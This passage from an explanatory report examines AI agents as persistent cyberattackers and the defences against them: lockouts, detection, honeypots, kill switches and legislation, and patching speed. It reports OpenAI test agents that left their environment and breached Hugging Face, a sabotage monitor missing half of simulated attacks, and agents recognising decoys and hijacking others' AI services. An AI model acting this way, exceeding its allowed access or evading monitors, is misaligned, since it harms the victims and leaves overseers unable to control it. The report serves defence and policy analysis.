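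A second proof of identity, such as a code or a security key, protects an account even when the attacker guesses the password. Microsoft says this stops more than 99% of attacks on identities. But in one password-spraying attack on 12.2 million accounts, a second check blocked a correct password in only 1.5% of the login attempts. Microsoft takes this as a sign that few of the accounts required a second check.

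### Locking out the wrong people

A service that locked accounts after one mistake would shut out real users who mistype or forget their passwords. *DALock* (2020), a paper that proposes a more selective lockout, simulated logins with real collections of passwords. In one simulation, a limit of three failures locked about 4% of accounts that nobody was attacking. A limit of ten failures left the attacker with about a 1% chance of success.

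NIST chose a limit of 100 failed attempts as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of restoring locked accounts. Restoring accounts is also risky, because an impostor can trick the support desk into granting access.

Attackers can trigger lockouts on purpose. A program that has no chance of guessing a password can still enter enough wrong ones to lock the owner out, and do so again as soon as the account reopens. Locking all 5,000 accounts at a company takes 15,000 wrong guesses if the limit is three, and 500,000 if it is 100. A stricter limit therefore makes it easier to disrupt the service, even though it makes breaking in harder. Most automatic lockouts are temporary for this reason, according to the NIST guidance reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*.

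Services can reduce the harm by treating familiar and unfamiliar logins differently. Microsoft counts failures from a user's usual login locations separately from failures elsewhere, so a stranger's wrong guesses are less likely to lock out the owner. The company does not guarantee that this will always work. *Pushing on String* similarly suggests exempting addresses with an earlier successful login from limits set off by a stranger's guesses, while still counting wrong guesses from those addresses.

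*DALock* proposes a lockout rule that gives more weight to wrong guesses that are popular passwords. Attackers try the most popular passwords first, but owners who mistype their own password rarely produce one of them, so the rule can lock out an attacker sooner and an owner later. In the simulation, it cut the attacker's success rate to 0.05% and the share of accounts locked by mistake to 0.08%. These are big improvements, but the paper compares the success rate with a limit of ten wrong guesses and the mistaken lockouts with a limit of three, so each comparison is with the simple rule that does worse on that measure. The method would also do little against an attacker who already has the right password from a leak.

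### Limits on the attacker's AI model

Companies that sell access to AI models can also cap a customer's requests or computing power, and they can close the account. A cap applies to everything the attacker does with the model, including activity that a login page can't limit, such as studying software privately or trying each of hundreds of targets once.

The fastest run through AISI's Zero Energy range cost about $50 in computation, which a programmer could easily spend on legitimate work. A usage cap low enough to prevent such a run would also restrict many honest customers, including people who test their own systems. A higher cap would still restrict an attacker who wanted to make thousands of long attempts, unless the attacker divided them among many accounts.

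Attackers can also switch models, as the operator in Unit 42's case did, or run an open-weight model whose use no provider can limit. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind closed ones at running attacks, the top of AISI's range. If that gap persists, a provider's limits can restrict access to the newest abilities for about seven months.

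## Can it be detected and shut down in time?

Rate limits slow an attack but rarely end it. To stop it, someone usually has to notice the attempts and cut the program off. Repeated failures give defenders many chances to notice the program, but once it gets in, they may have less than half an hour before it spreads to a second machine.

### Each failure leaves a record

Most business systems automatically log events such as logins, requests and errors. An intruder with one stolen password may add only a single entry that looks like anyone else's login. A learning attacker needs many attempts, so it usually leaves hundreds or thousands of entries in a live target's logs before it learns much about that target.

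Repeated attempts also help the defender, because the chance of discovery grows according to the same formula. If each failed attempt has a 0.5% chance of leading someone to discover the attack, the chance of discovery after 500 failures is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%.

AI agents also leave some distinctive traces. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, an account of a ransomware attack on a company, advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of requests, many logins at once, and rapid switching between refused and accepted requests, which is how trial and error appears in a log. The advice fits Google's remark that attackers' current AI tools give up stealth for speed.

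An attacker can avoid these patterns by going slowly, but it then learns slowly too. At one attempt a day, 1,000 attempts take almost three years, and the owner will probably have replaced or updated much of the system by then. Monitoring can therefore help even when it catches nobody, but it can't detect or slow attempts made on a private copy of the target's software.

### Why alarms go unanswered

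Security software raises an alarm when log entries look suspicious, but most suspicious entries are harmless. Suppose a company's systems log ten million events a day, and an intruder causes 50 of them. Software that flags 90% of the intruder's events and one in 10,000 of the others would raise 45 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 22 people a full working day.

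Some companies miss real warnings. In 2013, thieves took about 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target. Staff of a US Senate committee later concluded that the company appeared not to have responded to several automatic warnings. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff read the alert about their test agents but let the test continue. If defenders act on only one in ten of the discoveries in the earlier example, the attacker's chance of being stopped after each failure falls to 0.05%. Over 500 failures, it is only 22%.

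AI models can read far more alarms than people can, but they have blind spots. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of the monitoring that Anthropic uses to spot sabotage by its own models. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor caught only eight in all ten trials, caught 12 in some trials, and missed 20 every time. Checking again would have helped with the 12, but probably not with the 20.

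The 92% figure is too optimistic for a monitor like this because it holds only if every failure has the same independent chance of giving the attacker away. An attacker whose attempts all fall into one blind spot could fail 500 times unnoticed. Further attempts would not make detection more likely, just as they would not help an attacker facing an impossible target.

Some intrusions also look like normal use. In Unit 42's case, the attacker took over the victim's AI service and ran later steps through it, which hid the agents' traffic among the company's ordinary AI requests.

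### 29 minutes and 14 days

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that in 2025, the latest year with annual figures, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident investigators at Mandiant, reports that intruders that year were inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 in the previous period. Mandiant attributes the rise to intruders who hid in edge devices, which connect a company's network to the outside and which standard monitoring often doesn't cover.

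The roughly 700-fold gap between CrowdStrike's 29-minute average and Mandiant's 14-day median is misleading because the average covers criminals, while the median includes spies who want to stay hidden for as long as possible. Both figures also leave out attackers who never got in. A company that locks a program out after its third failed attempt won't call Mandiant, so the median is poor evidence of how often defenders stop an attacker early.

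AI agents can finish an intrusion long before 14 days have passed. Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, reports that on May 10, 2026, an attacker went from first entry to copying a database in less than an hour. Sysdig, the security company that observed the attack, believes an AI agent carried out the steps after entry. In the ransomware case, a person set the goals and AI agents did most of the work in under ten hours. Unit 42 thinks several teams of human specialists would have needed around two weeks. A rule protecting the company's code from unapproved changes stopped the agents from planting backdoors in it, but the rest of the attack continued.

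Whether people can respond in time depends on which of these attacks they face. Under a rule OpenAI adopted for its own agents after the Hugging Face incident, staff who receive an alarm must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A response 30 minutes after an outside intruder gets in would interrupt a ten-hour attack near its start and might save the database in Sysdig's case, but CrowdStrike's average criminal would have moved beyond the first machine a minute earlier.

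Software can respond in seconds. Unit 42 recommends automated procedures that cancel passwords, end logged-in sessions and isolate accounts at the same time. But in the example with 45 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, software that cut off an account at every alarm would interrupt legitimate work about 22 times for each correct response. Automatic shutdown therefore makes most sense for alarms that are rarely false.

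### Do decoys catch AI agents?

Defenders can set up a decoy system, called a honeypot, for intruders to find. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of AI agents and planted passwords, explains that any activity on a honeypot is suspicious because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. Defenders can also hide false passwords among real ones and raise an alarm when someone tries a false one.

Decoys are a particular problem for an attacker that learns by exploring. If 5 of a company's 100 machines are decoys and an agent tries 20 machines at random, it has a 68% chance of touching at least one decoy. Anything it learns there may also be false, which could spoil its later attempts.

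Decoys have caught at least some agents. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put a decoy server on the public internet for about three months and recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts. They identified eight possible AI agents, roughly one per million attempts, by planting hidden instructions that an AI model might follow and timing the replies. The rate is now badly out of date, and the method may be too, since developers increasingly train models to ignore hidden instructions.

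Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an agent identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% of the time without that help. If the agent in the example above skipped every decoy it recognised, its chance of touching one would be 3% with the instructions and 59% without them. A decoy that closely imitates the company's own machines might be harder to spot than widely available decoy software. An agent wary of decoys may also avoid real machines that it mistakes for them, which would benefit the company.

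More realistic decoys have traditionally been riskier to run, because they give an intruder more to misuse. In their survey of the field, *SoK*, Bridges and Mitchell (2025) examine whether AI models could solve this by imitating a system. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes luring agents into an isolated copy.

There is less evidence that decoys prevent intrusions. *Optional Traps* points out that few studies compare a system with decoys to an equally well-secured one without them. Without that comparison, a defender who fixes a weakness and adds a decoy at the same time can't tell which kept the agent out.

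### Who can switch the attacker off?

The person or company running the attacking program has the most complete control over it. This operator can stop the program, shut down the machines and delete the saved notes within minutes. A criminal operator doesn't want to, so this control matters mainly when an agent attacks something without being asked to. OpenAI had this control throughout the Hugging Face attack but didn't know it needed to use it. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but it's easier to design a monitor for an attack you have already studied than for a new one.

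Even an operator who wants to shut an agent down may not be able to reach everything it is running. Large AI systems run on many machines, so switching off one machine isn't enough. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents took over an unrelated company's public service for running code and carried out the rest of the attack from there. Switching off the model stops an agent from deciding what to do next, but it doesn't necessarily stop ordinary programs the agent has left running on other people's machines.

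The company that provides the AI model can refuse or slow requests, or close the customer's account. Closing an account is quick, but finding out what the customer is doing can take much longer. The customer may then switch to another company's model, as in Unit 42's earlier case.

An attacker may not need an account. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that looks for other people's unprotected AI services and runs on their computing power, so the owners pay for the attack. The security company Symantec found the agent with a decoy posing as one of these services, and published its findings in October 2026. The agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including breaking into systems, stealing login details and reinfecting machines that their owners had cleaned.

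Symantec captured the instructions in the summer, but its decoy didn't run the attacker's tools. The instructions are therefore good evidence of what somebody built the agent to do, but weak evidence of how well it works. The decoy's 127,000 recorded requests don't measure the agent's activity either, because they came from tens of thousands of addresses and included requests from other visitors.

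With this design, closing one hijacked account or service may still not be enough, because the agent can move to another. Closing it also cuts off the legitimate user it belongs to. If each hijacked service lasts two days before its owner notices, and the agent needs an hour to find a replacement, the agent would be running about 98% of the time. Defenders could reduce that share by securing exposed AI services, which would make replacements harder to find.

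If the attacker runs an open-weight model on machines it controls, no AI provider can switch it off. The machines still need a connection to reach the victim, and many attackers rent their machines. A hosting company can disconnect a rented server in minutes, but it often learns of an attack only when someone complains, and it can't shut down copies the attacker keeps elsewhere. Some agents, like those that ran on ARTEX, change addresses within minutes, so a host that acts on a complaint the next day may disconnect a server the attacker has already left.

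The target doesn't need to know who the attacker is to close accounts, change passwords, disconnect machines or, in an emergency, take its whole network offline. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents before it knew whose they were.

But the target has to close every route back in, and in the ransomware case the agents set up several overlapping routes. If an intruder has five and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each, the defenders will find all five only 59% of the time. An agent can also use a remaining route to reopen those that defenders have closed, which is why Unit 42 recommends closing them all at once. Even after a complete cleanup, the attacker can use whatever it learned to try again or attack someone else.

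Authorities can seize machines, arrest people and order companies to act, but only where their legal powers apply and usually more slowly than an intruder works. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models after researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models worldwide. The department lifted the controls later that month.

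No attack was under way in that case, and the order cut off every customer because of what some might do. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for using it. The British government rejected a proposed emergency switch because blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still get it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

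### WannaCry stopped by luck

A researcher with no control over the attacker or its victims did the most to stop WannaCry, one of the fastest-spreading attacks on record. The self-spreading ransomware began locking files around the world on May 12, 2017, and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address for about $10, hoping to track the infections. He learned only afterwards that WannaCry's makers had written it to stop if the address answered, and that his registration had made most new copies shut themselves down.

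The shutdown didn't unlock files that WannaCry had already locked, and computers that couldn't reach the address remained at risk. Versions without the check appeared within days. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, which protected any computer that had it installed, whatever the program did.

WannaCry was a fixed program, and every copy had the same off switch. A learning attacker might detect that its copies were stopping and change whatever they had in common. Today's agents often depend on the same AI provider, though, which can stop them all at once by cutting off the model. Attackers can avoid that dependence by using hijacked services or open-weight models, so a future attack like WannaCry may have no off switch.

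### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It covers a system only if it took more than $100 million of computing to develop and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

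Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. Incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

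Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. They could ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before new members take office in January. If that fails, supporters will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will by then be in the leadership of the House's Democratic majority. In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act stalled in September when Rand Paul blocked an attempt to advance it without a full vote, as Touchberry (2026) reports in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill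 switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*.

The House bill may not cover the Hugging Face attack, which its supporters cite as a reason to pass it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. This exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But nearly all of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI wasn't offering to customers, and the bill doesn't cover such models. The poor fit is less surprising given that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

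Other objections are that an off switch might not work and could do harm. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would still depend on companies' cooperation and that future models might find ways around the switch. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Nikki Bhargava says the switch would be costly and difficult to build. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that the switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and they favor better testing and more secure design instead.

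The danger to infrastructure is plausible. If a hospital or power company depends on a model, anyone who can trigger the model's shutdown can disrupt the hospital's or company's services, much as an attacker can lock people out of their accounts by entering wrong passwords. The bill directs the department to consider this risk and allows for a switch to a backup system, but this helps only organisations that have a backup ready.

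Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when. The House bill does give the decision to Homeland Security and lists the available measures. It is vaguer about when to use them, since "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe a minor malfunction as well as a disaster.

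For learning attackers in general, the bill's limited reach is a bigger problem. It would give the government no power over a criminal who runs a downloaded model privately, and most intrusions cause far less than $100 million in damage. The reporting deadline is also much too long to help the victim of a ten-hour attack. The bill could be more useful against a campaign that runs for weeks through a large provider, if the provider recognises what is happening.

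Shutting down a program on an attacker's own machines would probably require controls in the hardware. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that work only with valid authorization. If authorities withdrew the authorization, even an open-weight model would lose its computing power. Versions exist, but the think tank says they aren't yet secure enough against skilled tampering. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to put the control in every new chip, and chips already in use without it would keep working.

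## Do defenders learn as fast as the attacker?

Repairing a flaw stops an attacker from using it, even if nobody can identify the attacker or switch the program off. AI now helps defenders find flaws much faster, but they repair flaws far more slowly than they find them, and many system owners take weeks to install a patch or never do. A target therefore often changes more slowly than an attacker learns, mainly because too few people are available to check, write and install patches.

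### Where the time goes

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it to the software's maker, who confirms the flaw, then writes and releases a patch. Each owner then has to learn about the patch, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine.

Someone who finds a security flaw customarily keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Patching the serious flaws that Anthropic's model found in open-source software took two weeks on average.

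Installing a fix usually takes longer. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* examines flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists because attackers have already used them. In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to fix one completely, up from 32 the year before. They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The median presumably leaves out flaws that organisations never finished fixing, so it understates the delay. CyberScoop reports that the data cover more than 13,000 organisations.

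Security Point Break (2026) reports that owners fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than in 2024. They still fell behind, because the total number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million, and the share they fixed fell from roughly 17% to 12%.

### A patch also informs attackers

A patch protects owners who install it, but it can leave the others worse off because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. In MalwareTips' *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck warns that attackers will quickly work back from a patch to an exploit. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which at least two groups used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before Microsoft patched it, and three more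 used it afterwards. The later groups may have learned about the flaw in some way other than studying the patch.

Suppose owners install a patch at a steady rate, so that half of the remaining systems get it every 43 days. If attacks begin after four days, as in the print-management campaign described earlier, 94% of systems are still unpatched. If half of the remaining systems get the patch every three days instead, only 40% are still unpatched when attacks begin. CISA now recommends patching the riskiest flaws within as little as three days.

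Estimates of how much time owners have to patch depend on the measure used. Mandiant estimates that the first attack on a flaw now comes an average of seven days before the patch, compared with 63 days after it in 2018. That average can be negative even if most first attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers first used eight flaws ten days after the patch and two others 75 days before it, the average would also be minus seven days.

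Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 flaws that attackers were first seen using in the first half of 2026. About 23% showed signs of attack on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80. That is longer than the 43 days owners take to install a patch, but half of the attacks come within 80 days, and some come before a patch exists.

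Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had risen 45% in six months. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that confirmed attacks on newly published serious flaws rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The two companies count different flaws over different periods, so both findings could be right. Installing patches faster could help with the many flaws that attackers first use after publication, but not with zero-days that have no patch.

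### What automated repair achieved

DARPA, which ran the 2016 contest between hacking programs, held the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. This contest rewarded programs for repairing flaws. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help to search 54 million lines of code based on real open-source software.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws. DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70, so older accounts give lower success rates.

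The 86% includes every flaw found by at least one of the seven systems, so a software maker running only one would probably find fewer. The contest also led to discoveries, and perhaps repairs, outside it. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 software projects while competing for bonus prizes, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Teams submitted a patch after an average of 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152. If an owner takes 43 days to install a patch, that is nearly 1,400 times as long as the system took to write it. Faster patch-writing is therefore most useful where installation is automatic.

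### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that defenders could search their software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. A month into the programme, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before.

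Some partners fixed these flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual in one release.

Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. The May figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

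| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

The backlog may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms. Anthropic can also miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But many more reports could follow. The models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those they checked.

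Many maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says backlogs have forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Companies can move faster when they repair their own code. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

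Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Glasswing's public records about five months after the programme began. The detailed ledger listed 202 fixes, but the dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

These discoveries are strong evidence that much widely used software has flaws still to be found, but weaker evidence that an attacker can get into a particular organisation. Garrity's half-year report counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used only 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all published flaws. A flaw may be in a part of the software that an outsider can't reach, or other defences may stop attackers from using it. Attackers may also start using some of these flaws later.

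### When more effort helps attackers first

If both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. On average, the defender will also have found a share D/N of the attacker's flaws, which are then no longer zero-days. The expected number left for the attacker is:

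A × (1 − D/N)

The table assumes there are ten flaws and that the attacker and the defender each find the same number of them. The last column shows the chance that the attacker has found at least one flaw the defender has missed.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected number left for the attacker | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | more than 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
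| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's earlier argument that defenders' searches therefore do little to reduce an attacker's supply of zero-days. But as both sides find more flaws, their discoveries overlap more, and once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the attacker's expected supply shrinks.

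The benefit may come very late if an attacker needs only one flaw. If each side has found nine of the ten flaws, the attacker still has a 90% chance of having found the one the defender missed. In practice, most intruders need to get through several stages, so the defender can stop them without finding every flaw.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. It also assumes that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. The Glasswing results contradict this last assumption, since maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. If both sides find all ten flaws but the defender patches one in eight, the attacker still has almost nine to use. For an owner, D should count only the flaws whose patches are installed.

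The assumption that discoveries are unrelated is probably too pessimistic about defenders. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes another case, in which the company AISLE found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours the defender. Early access makes the overlap more useful to defenders, but only if they install the patches before attackers get a similar model.

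### Do the flaws run out?

Few undiscovered flaws may remain in curl. According to Garrity's account of a post by Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, Mythos Preview reported five flaws. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security risk, and one was a real vulnerability. We would expect this if earlier searches had already removed most of the flaws.

However, when a model stops finding flaws, there may still be others that it can't find. A newer model found many flaws in Firefox soon after Mozilla had used an older one. Some may have been in new code, but others were probably old flaws that the older model had missed. A defender who finds everything today's model can find may therefore have to search again when a better one arrives.

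WordPress, a system for building websites, is a harder case because developers keep adding new code. Users can extend it with thousands of plugins from separate developers. Content management systems, which include WordPress, accounted for a third of the flaws in Garrity's half-year count, and many of these were in WordPress plugins. Recorded attacks on plugin flaws have risen since 2024, partly because record-keeping has improved.

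Suppose a piece of software gains two new flaws a month, and its developers repair half of all its flaws at the end of each month. The number of flaws eventually settles at four before each round of repairs and two after it. If the developers repair 90% each month, it settles at about 2.2 before and 0.2 after. Flaws still appear, but they don't last as long on average, so an attacker has to keep finding new ones.

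Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive long-run advantage if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than developers add new ones. Developers could make this easier by searching new code before they release it, since a flaw that never reaches users needs no patch. Attackers would then also have no patch to study.

### When both sides learn

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2023) tested whether a program could learn to defend a network by trial and error. The best defender stopped attackers from reaching their goals up to 95% of the time. The researchers trained four defenders in an abstract simulation (Dark Reading, *Researchers Create an AI Cyber Defender That Reacts to Attackers*). The strongest one stopped 79% of the least sophisticated attacks midway (ExecutiveGov, *PNNL Study Demos Deep Reinforcement Learning AI as Proactive Cyber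 Defense Tool*).

The three types of attacker differed in skill, but only the defenders learned. So the study shows that a defender can adapt to familiar kinds of attacker, but not who would win if both sides kept improving. A program in an abstract simulation can also practise on as many attacks as it needs. On a real network, it would see far fewer, mixed in with millions of ordinary events, and a mistake could interrupt legitimate work.

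Balassone and colleagues ran fifteen-minute matches in which AI teams attacked and defended at the same time, but these were too short to show much about learning. The race described earlier gives a rough idea of what to expect. When the chance of a block stayed at 1% per attempt, steady learning raised the attacker's overall chance of getting in from 9% to 69%. If the chances of a block and of a successful intrusion both rise by 0.1 percentage points with every attempt, the attacker gets in 40% of the time.

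The attacker does much better here than if neither side had learned, even though both improve equally. The defender starts with a tenfold advantage, and adding the same amount to both sides' chances gradually shrinks it. If both chances instead grew by the same percentage, the attacker would still succeed only about 9% of the time. The example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates how a defender can lose much of a large advantage while learning as fast as the attacker in absolute terms.

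### Who is left behind

Small businesses face many of the same attacks as large ones, often with fewer resources. Verizon counted 7,152 breaches among small and medium-sized businesses. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* (2026) quotes Verizon's finding that many ransomware attacks on small organisations are opportunistic. In 29% of these cases, attackers took advantage of an unpatched flaw in an edge device.

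Most small businesses can't search their suppliers' code for flaws, even with a very good AI model. They depend on the supplier to produce a patch and on someone to install it. Automatic updates would probably help them more than early access to a model, although a failed update can stop a business from working.

Hospitals can be slower still. Patching software in health care takes 491 days on average, according to Jen Roberts of the US health research agency that helped fund the AI Cyber Challenge, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. She describes regional hospital chains and smaller health-care institutions as "target rich, but cyber poor". The 491-day average is about eleven times Verizon's median, but a few systems left unpatched for many years can raise an average far above the median.

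Some equipment can't be updated, often because its maker has stopped supporting it. The problem is common enough that CISA issued a directive on unsupported edge devices in early 2026. Even when a patch exists, it may not reach every device. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The developers have patched wolfSSL, but a device that contains the old version still needs an update from its manufacturer.

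If that update never comes, the owner can replace the device, disconnect it or restrict what can reach it. Otherwise the flaw stays open, and the public patch may help attackers find it. An attacker can then spend months learning how to break into the device, and what it learns will not go out of date.

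## Is this a new kind of threat?

Programs have broken into computers with nobody at the keyboard since 1988, so automation alone doesn't make an attacker new. A learning attacker would be new in kind, and not just faster or cheaper, if it passed at least one of four tests:

1. It does something that earlier automation could not.
2. It defeats defences that held before.
3. It puts attacks within reach of people who could not mount them.
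4. It removes a human limit, such as fatigue, cost or fear of arrest.

If more people can attack but the old defences still work, system owners mainly need to apply those defences more widely. If the defences fail, somebody has to invent better ones.

### What earlier programs could already do

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released the Morris worm on November 2, 1988. It spread across the early internet by itself. It had several ways into a machine and tried another if one failed, and it guessed passwords from a built-in list. By a rough estimate at the time, it reached 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers. Copies piled up on the same machines until many slowed to a standstill, which exposed the worm. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and circulated fixes within about a day.

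The Morris worm already kept retrying intrusions without human direction in 1988. But it could use only the few routes Morris had written into it, so closing those routes stopped every copy.

Password-guessing programs are far more persistent than any AI agent, but they learn almost nothing from a wrong guess.

Fuzzing is closer to learning. A fuzzer feeds a program random input until the program fails. Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin reported in 1990 that random input crashed or froze a quarter to a third of the standard Unix programs they tried. Many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached a new part of the program and build the next ones from them, so later tries depend on earlier ones. These fuzzers have found thousands of previously unknown flaws without using an AI model.

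A fuzzer usually produces a crash. A person has to work out why the software failed and whether an intruder could use the flaw, and then write the exploit. The programs in DARPA's 2016 contest automated those steps too, but on a simplified system built for the contest.

An agent that reasons about its failures can work out why an attempt failed and then try something that nobody listed in advance. Unit 42's agent inferred that the owner's settings had blocked its exploit and switched to another product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that both had extra protection, and combined them into working attacks. Earlier automation could do parts of this work, but not all of it on software of that quality, so the learning attacker does something new.

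### Defences that held until recently

The results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest mock network, are the best evidence that old defences are failing. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that even GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two models that solved it, finished 11 runs before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth.

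Those defences had held against earlier AI models, but human specialists have broken into well-protected browsers for years, and some compete for prizes by doing so. Such browsers were safe only from attackers who couldn't do this work themselves or pay someone who could, and that group is shrinking.

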